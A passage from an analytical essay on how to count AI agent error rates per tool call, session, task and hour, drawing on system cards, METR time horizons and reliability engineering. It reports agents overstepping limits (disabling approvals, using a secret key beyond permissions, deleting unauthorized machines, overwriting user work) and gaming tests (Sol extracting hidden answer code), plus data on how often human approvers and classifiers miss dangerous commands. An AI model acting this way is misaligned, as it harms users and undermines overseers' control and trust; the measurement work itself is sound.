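An agent's developer has at least as much freedom as these engineers, because the developer can change both which calls count and the size of each call. A published rate should therefore come with a list of the calls that count. Medical researchers have not always made their denominators clear. *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, another systematic review, found 23 publications that seemed to divide errors by the number of doses observed. When the reviewers asked the original researchers, five confirmed this, nine said they had used total opportunities for error, and nine did not answer.

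### Approval rules for one type of action

These problems mostly disappear when a decision concerns only one type of call. Suppose a company is deciding whether to let its coding agent push code without asking. In the past year, the agent pushed 600 times, three of them to the wrong branch, which is an error rate of 0.5% per push. File reads aren't counted, and the pushes are roughly comparable to one another. Session length doesn't matter either, because a reviewer would approve or reject each push separately.

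The company also needs to know how many of the three errors a reviewer would have stopped, which is another rate per call. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt altered to show a clearly dangerous command, so approvals of harmless commands could not affect the result. The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while Claude Code's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

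The experiment comes from the classifier's vendor, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. If the company's reviewers did no better than the testers, they would read 600 prompts a year and stop, on average, fewer than one of the three wrong pushes. Fatigue may partly explain the low catch rate, since the testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

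Counting errors for a narrower type of call can lead to a better rule. Suppose 550 of the pushes went to developers' own branches and 50, including all three wrong ones, went to the main branch. The error rate is zero for the first group and 6% for the second. The company could require the agent to get approval only for pushes to the main branch. Its reviewers would see 50 prompts a year instead of 600 and would still review every wrong push.

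## Counting errors per session and per task

A company can decide about pushes one at a time, but people usually hand agents longer stretches of work. A developer who gives an agent a job and goes to lunch wants to know how likely she is to find damage when she returns. Error rates per session and per task measure that likelihood better than rates per tool call. Sessions are easier to count than tasks because the product logs them. Tasks correspond better to what the user wants, but someone usually has to infer them from the log.

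### Where a session begins and ends

Suppose a developer sends an agent 40 requests in a five-day week, and the agent makes two consequential errors. The damage she has to repair is the same however she divides the requests into sessions, but the error rate per session changes. It is 2 if she resumes the same session every morning, 0.4 if she starts a new session each day, and 0.05 if she starts one for each request.

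Session lengths also vary between products. Tang and colleagues found a median of eight user messages per session in OpenCode, five in Claude Code, three in Cursor and one in Codex. Comparing Codex with OpenCode by errors per session would therefore compare errors over roughly one request with errors over roughly eight.

Session length also affects the comparison between code editors and the command line. Editor sessions had 2.6 times as many misalignment episodes per turn, but command-line sessions contain more turns. Tang and colleagues' published breakdowns imply about 0.85 episodes per editor session and 0.68 per command-line session, a ratio of only 1.25.

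Agents that run on a schedule are harder to count by session. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's September 2026 flagship model, describes a simulated job in which a user asked for a helper to check for failing code every hour. Astra gave the helper much broader permissions than the work required and turned off approval for individual actions. Under the counting rule given earlier, this is one error in the session where Astra created the helper. If the product logs every hourly run as a session, the helper adds 168 sessions a week to the denominator. Publishers can avoid this by reporting scheduled sessions separately from those a person started.

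Subagents can have the same effect. A session with ten subagents is one session in Tang and colleagues' data, but a product that logs each subagent separately would record eleven. A single error would then give a rate of 0.09 errors per session instead of 1.

### The mean and the share affected

"Errors per session" can refer to two quantities. The *mean* is the number of errors divided by the number of sessions. The *share affected* is the percentage of sessions with at least one error. If an agent makes one error in each of 10 sessions out of 100, the mean is 0.1 and the share affected is 10%. If it makes all ten errors in one session, the mean is still 0.1, but the share affected is 1%. The second case affects far fewer users but leaves one with ten errors to repair.

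If errors occur independently and every session has the same expected number of them, the mean determines the share:

$$\text{share affected} = 1 - e^{-m}$$

Here *m* is the mean number of errors per session. When errors are rare, *m* almost equals the share of sessions with at least one error. For example, a mean of 0.01 gives a share of just under 1%. The gap grows as errors become more common, because more sessions contain several.

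Tang and colleagues report 16,118 episodes in 20,574 sessions, a mean of 0.78 per session. If the episodes were independent, about 54% of sessions would contain at least one.

### Evidence that errors cluster

Tang and colleagues also looked at consecutive sessions in the same repository. The chance that a session had at least one episode was 51.9% if the previous session had one and 33.6% if it had none. Both are below the 54% expected if sessions were independent.

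These two probabilities also give a rough estimate of the share affected. If the share *p* stays about the same from one session to the next, then

$$p = 0.519p + 0.336(1-p)$$

and *p* is about 41%. An affected session would then contain 1.9 episodes on average, compared with 1.4 if the episodes were independent. The episodes therefore seem to be concentrated in fewer sessions than chance alone would produce.

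Longer sessions offer more chances for something to go wrong, so this doesn't show that one error causes another. At the command-line rate of 0.051 episodes per turn, a session with the median five messages would have about a 23% chance of at least one episode, and a session with 59 messages, the 95th percentile, about a 95% chance. A mixture of short and long sessions would bring the share below 54% even if every turn were equally risky.

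The developer may also matter, since someone who complains readily will have more affected sessions than someone who quietly fixes the code. The 41% is also uncertain because it comes only from sessions with a neighbour in the same repository, and repositories with many sessions contribute most of the pairs.

The kinds of error that recur are better evidence of shared causes. Tang and colleagues took pairs of neighbouring sessions that both contained misalignment and compared the types. If the first session had a badly formed command or a wrong path, the second was 4.1 times as likely as an average session in these pairs to have one too. For faulty code, the ratio was 1.6. Session length can't easily explain why the same type recurs, but an unusual computer setup or a difficult project could. The 4.1 is less certain than it looks because command errors were the rarest of the seven types,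 at 3% of episodes.

The 1,372 episodes that caused damage average 0.067 per session, or about one for every 15 sessions. If they occurred independently, about 6.5% of sessions would have at least one, which is nearly the same as the mean. They may cluster more or less than the milder episodes. Clustering also makes an estimated rate less certain than it would be if the same number of sessions had independent episodes.

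### A deployed agent at Meta

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of *trajectories* affected by errors for a coding agent that thousands of developers use at Meta. A trajectory is the full record of the user's messages and the agent's steps. It can include follow-up tasks, so it is closer to a session than to a task.

They sampled about 42,900 trajectories over five weeks, and a language model checked each one for four kinds of misbehaviour:

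| Misbehaviour | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 15.95% |
| Repeated tool call failures | 14.02% |
| Unrequested changes | 6.62% |
| Loops | 5.21% |
| At least one of these | 29.2% |

The four rates add up to 41.8% rather than 29.2% because some trajectories contain several kinds of misbehaviour. The sum is the average number of kinds per trajectory, 0.42. The average number of errors may be higher, because ten unrequested changes in one trajectory count only once.

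The 29.2% is also probably much higher than the rate of consequential errors. An agent stuck in a loop wastes time but often leaves nothing to repair, and the "did not follow instructions" category includes explaining too much. Unrequested changes, at 6.6%, come closest to consequential errors. That figure is approximate because Nanda and colleagues required their classifiers to be right in at least 80% of the cases they flagged. Up to a fifth of the flags could therefore be false, and classifiers tuned this way tend to miss real cases.

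A separate experiment shows how far the mean number of flags per trajectory can exceed the share of trajectories affected. The system checked the agent's work every five steps in 711 trajectories, without intervening. It flagged misbehaviour at 18.6% of 3,864 checks, or about 719 times, which is roughly one flag per trajectory. If 29% of these trajectories were affected, as in the larger sample, the affected ones averaged about 3.5 flags each. Some of these flags are probably repeats, because the system reads the whole trajectory at every check and can flag the same problem again.

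Sessions are a good unit for Meta's main experiment, in which half of the live traffic received automatic corrections for 15 days. Engineers had to intervene 4.2% less often per session in that half. Both groups used the same product, so a session meant the same thing in each. The corrections sometimes led the agent to stop and ask the user for guidance, which adds turns and would have diluted a rate per turn. The rate per session would still be misleading if the corrections changed how often engineers started new sessions.

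### Finding tasks in a log

To count errors per task, a rater has to decide which messages in a log belong to the same goal. A developer might ask an agent to add a search box, then to make it narrower, then to move it to the top of the page, and finally to fix a typo on another page. A rater could count this as one task, two or four. If the agent made one error, the rate would be 1, 0.5 or 0.25 errors per task.

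Two tasks is the most sensible count, because the typo could have been fixed on its own, while the second and third messages refine the first request. Developers often refine requests this way, so counting every message as a task would usually make the denominator too large.

It is often hard to tell how a task ended. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9.3% of their episodes. In the others, the developer may have fixed the problem alone, accepted it or given up. Tang and colleagues also removed about 1,800 records in their evidence check because the model used to read the logs had recorded a failure when the session had ended before the agent could finish.

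The denominator should be tasks started, including those with no clear ending, because users sometimes abandon a task after the agent has done damage. Suppose users start 100 tasks and abandon 20, and the agent does damage in six tasks, four of which are abandoned for that reason. The agent has then done damage in 6% of the tasks started but only 2.5% (two of 80) of the tasks completed.

Even when a tester counts tasks perfectly, a food order and a database migration each count as one task. An error rate per task is therefore easiest to interpret when the tester publishes the list of tasks, or at least describes their mix.

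### OpenAI's test of 100 tasks

OpenAI's January 2025 test of Operator gives an early example of an error rate for a fixed set of tasks. Operator ran without its safeguards and made 13 errors on 100 prompts, which included purchases and email management.

A user could have reversed eight of the errors within a few minutes. OpenAI described the other five as irreversible to some degree or possibly severe. In those five, Operator emailed the wrong person, ordered the wrong food, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and twice wrongly removed labels from a large number of emails.

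The sample is small. If each error occurred on a different prompt, the 95% confidence interval for the share of tasks with an error runs from about 8% to 21%. For the five more serious errors, it runs from about 2% to 11%. These intervals account only for random sampling variation, not for the possibility that real users' requests differ from the ones OpenAI expected. OpenAI counted errors rather than affected tasks, so if two errors occurred on one prompt, the share of tasks affected would be below 13%.

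OpenAI says that confirmation prompts reduced the risk by about 90%, which would leave one or two errors per 100 tasks. On a separate set of 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. To get 90%, OpenAI probably assumed that users catch nearly every mistake they are asked to confirm. If they caught half, confirmations would stop only 46% of the errors and leave about seven of the 13. The testers in Anthropic's approval experiment caught far fewer than half of the dangerous commands.

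The 13% figure is for a model that OpenAI has since replaced, and the company's next two documents on computer-use agents have no comparable count. OpenAI (2025) reported that the confirmation rate rose from 92% to 94% when it moved Operator to a newer model, o3, in May 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published in July, gives a confirmation rate of 91% for Operator's successor.

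A confirmation rate measures how often the agent asks, not how often it is wrong. An agent that asks every time could still choose the wrong product in half its orders. The July document also reports that the agent passed all eight manual tests for accidentally sharing sensitive data. Eight passes are weak evidence, because an agent that leaked data in 31% of such tasks would pass all eight about 5% of the time.

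### Newer figures

OpenAI's document on Astra has two newer rates, but neither repeats the Operator test. The first comes from computer and browser tasks in realistic workplace programs. Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized payment or a data leak, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the models also received the written policy on when to ask for approval, which users get by default, Sol's rate fell to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%.

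Operator's 13% mistake rate is not directly comparable with the later 3.4%. OpenAI designed the newer tasks to be difficult, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, while the Operator prompts were meant to be typical. The definitions of an error also differ, since the Operator count included minor nuisances. Comparing Astra with Sol is much safer because both models faced the same tests.

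The rate for a particular outcome may have a different denominator from the overall rate. With the policy, Astra made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of cases and leaked data in 4.5%, but its overall rate of unintended outcomes was 3.0%. The three rates can't all have the same denominator, because every case with a leak also counts as a case with an unintended outcome. OpenAI presumably divided the number of leaks by the number of tasks that tested for leaks.

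The second figure looks much lower. OpenAI took 54,218 coding "tasks" from its staff's use of Codex and had each model redo part of the work with simulated tools. A monitoring model flagged Astra 34 times (0.063%) and Sol 73 times (0.135%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

In this simulation, a "task" is one turn, because OpenAI kept the earlier conversation fixed and had the model redo only the agent's last turn. If a whole task took five turns, each with the same independent risk, Astra's rate per task would be about 0.3%. The flags also don't measure damage. In one case, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages, which exceeded its permissions whether or not it harmed anyone.

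### Succeeding and doing damage

Task success and damage can vary independently, so a test has to score both. OpenAI developed such a test after noticing that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits a user had made during the work. The test includes such edits and checks whether the agent overwrites them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives one score for avoiding overwrites and another for both avoiding them and completing the task correctly. Sol scored 0.83 and 0.44. If these scores are shares of runs, they can be divided into three outcomes:

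| Model | Correct, nothing overwritten | Not correct, nothing overwritten | User's work overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 39% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32% | 41% | 27% |

GPT-5.5 and Sol are tied in the first column, but Sol overwrote the user's work in 17% of runs, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. The combined score alone doesn't show this difference, and the two published scores don't show how many of the damaging runs completed the task. These percentages can't be used as rates for ordinary work because OpenAI deliberately created a conflict for the agent to run into.

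An agent can also fail at the task and do damage in the same attempt. In a case from OpenAI's internal use, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. A success rate would count this as a failure, the same as if Sol had only reported that it couldn't find the machines.

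### Which runs to leave out

Test results also depend on how the tester handles runs that don't fit the intended categories. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models, encountered this problem when trying to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

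METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
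| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement.

Leaving out the doubtful runs changed the set of tasks METR had chosen. It removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about Sol's limits, which is why the interval in the second row extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

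An error rate can also depend on how the tester counts runs in which the agent cheats. Suppose an agent cheats in 20 of 100 runs and does damage in 3 of the other 80. The damage rate is 3% if the tester keeps the cheating runs in the denominator as harmless, and 3.75% if the tester leaves them out. If the tester counts cheating itself as an error, the error rate is 23%. Under the counting rule used here, cheating that leaves nothing to repair isn't a consequential error, so 3% is the right figure, provided someone has checked the cheating runs for damage. The tester should still publish the number of cheating runs so readers who prefer another rule can recalculate the rate.

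## Counting errors per hour of autonomy

An agent that runs all night may finish one long job or fifty short ones, so an error rate per task is of limited use in deciding how often a colleague should check on it. That decision requires the expected number of errors per *hour of autonomy*, an hour in which the agent works without human direction. There are at least four ways to count these hours, although they look more uniform than sessions or tasks.

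### Four clocks

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent a job that would take a skilled programmer about six hours. The agent plans for 10 minutes, starts four subagents, and waits 30 minutes while they work in parallel. It then spends 5 minutes combining their results. The developer watches for the first 15 minutes and then leaves. While she is away, one of the subagents deletes a folder of test data unrelated to the job.

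| Clock | What it measures | Amount | Errors per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | From the start of the work to the end | 45 minutes | 1.3 |
| Summed agent time | The working time of every agent, added up | 2 hours 15 minutes | 0.44 |
| Unwatched time | Elapsed time with no human watching | 30 minutes | 2 |
| Human time | What a skilled person would need for the task | 6 hours | 0.17 |

The highest rate is 12 times the lowest, and all four describe one deleted folder.

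Elapsed time is the easiest to record, but the publisher has to decide whether to count the time an agent spends waiting. If an agent watches an inbox all day and is busy for one hour in 24, counting the idle hours makes its error rate 24 times lower. The agent has almost no opportunity to take a wrong action during those hours, so it is better to leave them out.

Unwatched time is closest to what most people mean by autonomy, but logs rarely record whether anyone was watching. Permission settings are a poor substitute. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Some of them were evidently watching, so counting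 every auto-approved hour as unwatched would overstate unwatched time.

### How long Claude Code works

Anthropic's own measure is elapsed time per turn, from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, and Anthropic suspects that a rapid influx of new users and a return from holiday projects to more tightly defined work both contributed to the fall.

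A 45-minute turn is 60 times as long as the median turn. At a steady 0.01 errors per hour, the chance of an error would be about 1 in 8,000 in a median turn and 1 in 130 in the long one. A single error rate per turn hides this difference, which is a good reason to record hours as well.

Anthropic contrasts these durations with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. METR's figure measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, and comes from tests with no user interruptions or real consequences. Anthropic's durations are elapsed times, which depend on the speed of the model and the user's computer.

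Most of the gap could arise because one figure measures how long a person would take and the other measures how long the agent runs. According to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent working six times as fast as a person would take 48 minutes to finish a task that takes a person 4 hours 49 minutes, and the longest Claude Code turns last about that long. Anthropic concludes, partly on other evidence, that people give Claude less freedom than it could handle. That may be true, but the gap between five hours and 45 minutes is weak evidence for it.

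### Faster agents look worse

Suppose an agent makes one consequential error in 200 tasks that take it half an hour each. It has worked for 100 hours, so its error rate is 0.01 per hour. A new version does the same things twice as fast. The 200 tasks now take 50 hours and the error rate doubles to 0.02 per hour, although users still have only one error to repair.

The effect also depends on equipment. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as fast as usual. If the agent spends half of each task generating output and the other half waiting for software tests to run, fast mode shortens the task from 30 minutes to 21, and the error rate rises to 0.014 per hour. Running the tests on a faster computer would raise the rate further.

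Running agents in parallel also shortens elapsed time. Two subagents that split a half-hour job evenly might finish it in 15 minutes, which would double the error rate per elapsed hour. Summed agent time corrects for this, since the two subagents still work for 30 minutes in total, but it doesn't correct for a faster model. Human time corrects for both, because the time a person needs for a task doesn't depend on how the agent does it.

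### Hours of human work

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizons that METR uses, which are measured in human working time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its test tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Each agent then attempts every task, normally six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

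However, an hour of human work isn't equally difficult for agents across tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of these tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 human minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The type of work matters even more. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. If a company moved its agent to work that is slow for people but easy for agents, errors per human hour would fall even though the agent hadn't changed.

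Time horizons also measure task failures, not consequential errors. A run counts as at most one failure, even if the agent does damage several times during it, so a horizon can't be converted into a rate of consequential errors. Horizons do provide unusually detailed evidence of how an agent's chance of success changes as tasks get longer.

### A half-life for agents

The *hazard rate* is the chance that something goes wrong in the next short stretch of work, given that nothing has gone wrong so far. It can rise, fall or stay constant as the work continues. Quoting one error rate per hour for jobs of every length means assuming that the hazard rate stays constant.

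Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results fit a constant hazard. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. If λ is the hazard rate, the chance of getting through a task of length *t* is

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

The 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks succeeds at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

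The model also predicts how far apart the 50% and 80% horizons should be. Setting the chance of success to 0.5 and then to 0.8 gives

$$\lambda T_{50} = -\ln 0.5 \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda T_{80} = -\ln 0.8$$

and dividing the second by the first removes λ:

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon, however capable the agent is. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing one stretch, its chance of completing three in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%.

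Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole task. He took this as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from their mistakes. The Terminal-Bench runs described earlier don't fit this well, since agents had recovered from an error in 71% of the successful runs. The hazard could still be constant for mistakes that agents don't recover from.

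### Testing the half-life

When Ord proposed the model, the best agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its two horizons were close to the predicted ratio. Later models fit less well:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | at least 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |

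The first two rows come from METR's original suite of 170 tasks, and the 27-minute figure is from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR tested Mythos Preview on the larger suite of 228 tasks. It regarded measurements above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable, so the first figure for Mythos is a lower bound. The figure of 3 hours 6 minutes comes from Blockchain News, a weaker source than METR. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

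In all three rows the measured 80% horizon is shorter than predicted, and for Opus 4.5 it is less than a third of the prediction. This is weaker evidence against a constant hazard than it seems. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and at the lower end a constant hazard would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, close to the measured 27 minutes. The two horizons also aren't independent, because METR reads both off one curve with only two parameters. An agent that gets better at very hard tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon.

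A comparison across many models changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

The parameter *s* sets the time scale, and *k* determines whether the hazard is constant (*k* = 1), rises (*k* above 1) or falls (*k* below 1). Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. With *k* at 0.6, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon should be about 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes than the 93 predicted by a constant hazard. Ord was still puzzled, because the large gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons had led him to expect an unusually low *k*, but Hamilton's estimate for the model was ordinary.

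The choice of curve matters most at the high reliability people usually want. For Opus 4.5, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 implies about 15 seconds. Any estimate of how long an agent can safely work alone that is extrapolated from a 50% horizon therefore depends mostly on the curve. METR thinks that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take around 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty.

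Success rates in real work also fall more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length would square the chance of success, so the second figure would be about 21%.

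### Hard tasks or long tasks

An agent's success rate can fall slowly as tasks get longer even if the hazard is constant within each task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with 0.1 failures per human hour, and half are hard, with 2 per hour. The agent completes 52% of one-hour tasks. A single constant hazard would predict 27% for two-hour tasks, but the agent completes 42%, nearly all of them easy. The hazard seems to decline because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, not because it becomes safer as it works.

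Real tasks do differ this much. METR reports that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running its models. Ord had raised the possibility of mixed difficulty in a footnote to his original paper.

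Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of this kind cannot rule out even a hazard that rises during a task, and proposes using repeated runs instead. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are exactly as likely to both succeed as one run of a comparable two-hour task is to succeed, because both require two hours without a failure. This is true at every level of difficulty, so mixing easy and hard tasks does not affect the comparison. If two short successes are more likely than one long success, the hazard rises during the task, and if they are less likely, it falls.

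Zhao applied the test to METR's published runs and found no clear sign of a falling hazard in any model. Pairs of runs from different batches pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data, and for three out of five in the newer data. But none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise when he used all pairs of runs on only the tasks for which METR had timed people. The test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task behaves like a short one continued. METR's data can't confirm either assumption, and Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint.

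So it is still unclear whether an agent's fifth hour is riskier than its first, even for task failures, and four good hours are not a reason to supervise it less closely.

### Failures on demand and failures per hour

Reliability engineers have long used both time and occasions as denominators. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply these methods to AI and allow exposure to be measured in miles, task-hours or tool calls, depending on the system. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, has a rule for choosing between time and occasions.

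Engineers choose how to measure a safety device's failures based on how often it has to act. If it has to act no more than once a year, as an emergency valve that closes when a tank overheats might, they grade it by the probability that it fails dangerously when needed. If it has to act more often, or works continuously like a controller that keeps a machine below a safe speed, they grade it by dangerous failures per hour.

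Each scale has four grades, called safety integrity levels. The lowest grade allows between 1 failure in 100 demands and 1 in 10 on the per-demand scale, or one dangerous failure every 100,000 to 1,000,000 hours on the hourly scale. Each higher grade is ten times as strict. A valve that fails one time in ten and has to act once a year fails dangerously about once in 88,000 hours, so the two scales nearly agree at that frequency. If the same valve had to act every day, it would fail dangerously about every ten days, and a per-demand grade would be badly misleading.

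A coding agent can resemble either kind of device, though these grades don't apply to it because it isn't safety equipment. An agent that books a trip when someone asks is like the valve, and its errors are easiest to interpret per task. An agent that adjusts a website's servers around the clock is like the controller and has no obvious tasks to count. Some agents do both, such as one that fixes bugs on request during the day and watches for failing tests at night. Their publishers should report errors per task for the requested work and errors per hour for the monitoring.

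The safeguards around an agent are closer to what the standard was written for. In Anthropic's approval experiment, Claude Code's automatic classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. If real commands resembled the ones in the test, and a company's agents attempted one dangerous command a year, one would get through about every nine years. At ten a day, about one would get through daily. The classifier's miss rate is the same in both cases, but the second company needs to know the number of misses per hour.

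### Planning supervision

Hours are the right unit for planning supervision because people work in shifts and check on agents at intervals. Suppose a company runs ten agents for eight hours every night, and they make 0.01 consequential errors per agent-hour. That comes to 80 agent-hours and an average of 0.8 consequential errors a night.

If someone checks all ten agents every two hours and finds every error, each check will find 0.2 errors on average, and an error will last about an hour before anyone sees it. With a single check at the end of the night, an error will last about four hours, and other agents may build on it in the meantime. The company therefore needs summed agent time to predict how many errors there will be, and elapsed time to decide when to check for them.

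The average is a poor guide to the number of errors on any particular night. If all ten agents work from the same faulty instructions, their errors will tend to occur together, and the company will see many quiet nights and a few bad ones, so it should plan enough staff for the bad ones.

The effect of speed on the hourly rate is useful for this purpose. If the company switches to a model that works twice as fast and gives it twice as many tasks, the agents will make 1.6 errors a night even if their error rate per task is unchanged. Someone will have to check every hour instead of every two hours to keep the average at 0.2 errors per check. But to choose between the two models, the company should compare their errors on the same tasks, because the new model's speed would make its hourly rate look worse.

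## Why rates on different denominators cannot be compared

A company choosing between two coding agents may find that one vendor publishes errors per 1,000 tool calls and the other publishes errors per session. To compare the two rates, the company would have to convert one into the other, but neither rate contains the information needed to do that.

### Converting one rate into another

For any fixed set of sessions,

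$$\frac{\text{errors}}{\text{sessions}} = \frac{\text{errors}}{\text{tool calls}} \times \frac{\text{tool calls}}{\text{sessions}}$$

The tool calls cancel, so the equation holds whenever all three fractions are calculated from the same sessions. If an agent makes 0.2 errors per 1,000 calls and averages 100 calls per session, it makes 0.02 errors per session. The same method works for turns, tasks and hours.

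Converting errors per call to errors per session means multiplying by the mean number of calls per session, which has to come from the same product, users and period as the errors. Both figures also have to be calculated from totals across all sessions. Suppose one session has 10 calls, another has 190, and the agent makes one error in each. The error rate is 2 errors in 200 calls, or 1%, and multiplying it by the mean of 100 calls per session correctly gives one error per session. Averaging the two sessions' error rates (10% and 0.5%) would give 5.3%, which converts to more than five errors per session.

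If publishers report the total numbers of errors, calls, turns, tasks, sessions and hours, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

### How a ranking reverses

Two hypothetical agents each complete 1,000 sessions. Agent A makes 10 errors and agent B makes 20, but B's sessions are much longer.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per session | 20 | 100 |
| Tasks per session | 1 | 4 |
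| Hours per session | 0.1 | 1 |
| Errors per 1,000 sessions | 10 | 20 |
| Errors per 1,000 tool calls | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Errors per 1,000 tasks | 10 | 5 |
| Errors per 1,000 hours | 100 | 20 |

B makes twice as many errors per session as A, but its sessions also involve five times as many calls, four times as many tasks and ten times as many hours. Because each of these increases is more than twofold, B has a lower error rate than A per call, per task and per hour.

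Agent A's vendor could truthfully advertise half as many errors per session as agent B, and B's vendor could truthfully advertise half as many errors per task as A. A customer with 4,000 tasks should expect 40 errors from A and 20 from B if the tasks are alike. If B's users tend to split their work into smaller tasks than A's users do, some or all of B's advantage disappears.

Travel statistics contain a well-known reversal of this kind. A widely reproduced set of British figures for the 1990s, based on data from the government's transport department, gives these death rates for passengers:

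| | Deaths per billion journeys | Deaths per billion hours | Deaths per billion km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 40 | 130 | 3.1 |
| Air | 117 | 31 | 0.05 |

Flying was about 60 times as safe as driving per kilometre and four times as safe per hour, but nearly three times as dangerous per journey. The results differ because the average flight was about 2,300 km long and the average car journey about 13 km (the first column divided by the last).

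Someone travelling from London to Rome covers a similar distance whether she flies or drives, so the rate per kilometre is closer to what she needs. It is still not exact, because fatal air accidents happen disproportionately around take-off and landing, which makes a short flight riskier per kilometre than a long one. Driving 300 km carries a risk of about 930 deaths per billion journeys. If a flight of the same distance carried the full average risk of 117 deaths per billion journeys, it would be eight times as safe as driving, rather than the 60 times implied by the rates per kilometre.

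An agent's risk can be just as uneven, for example if most of its consequential errors happen when it publishes finished work.

### Borrowing the exposure from another study

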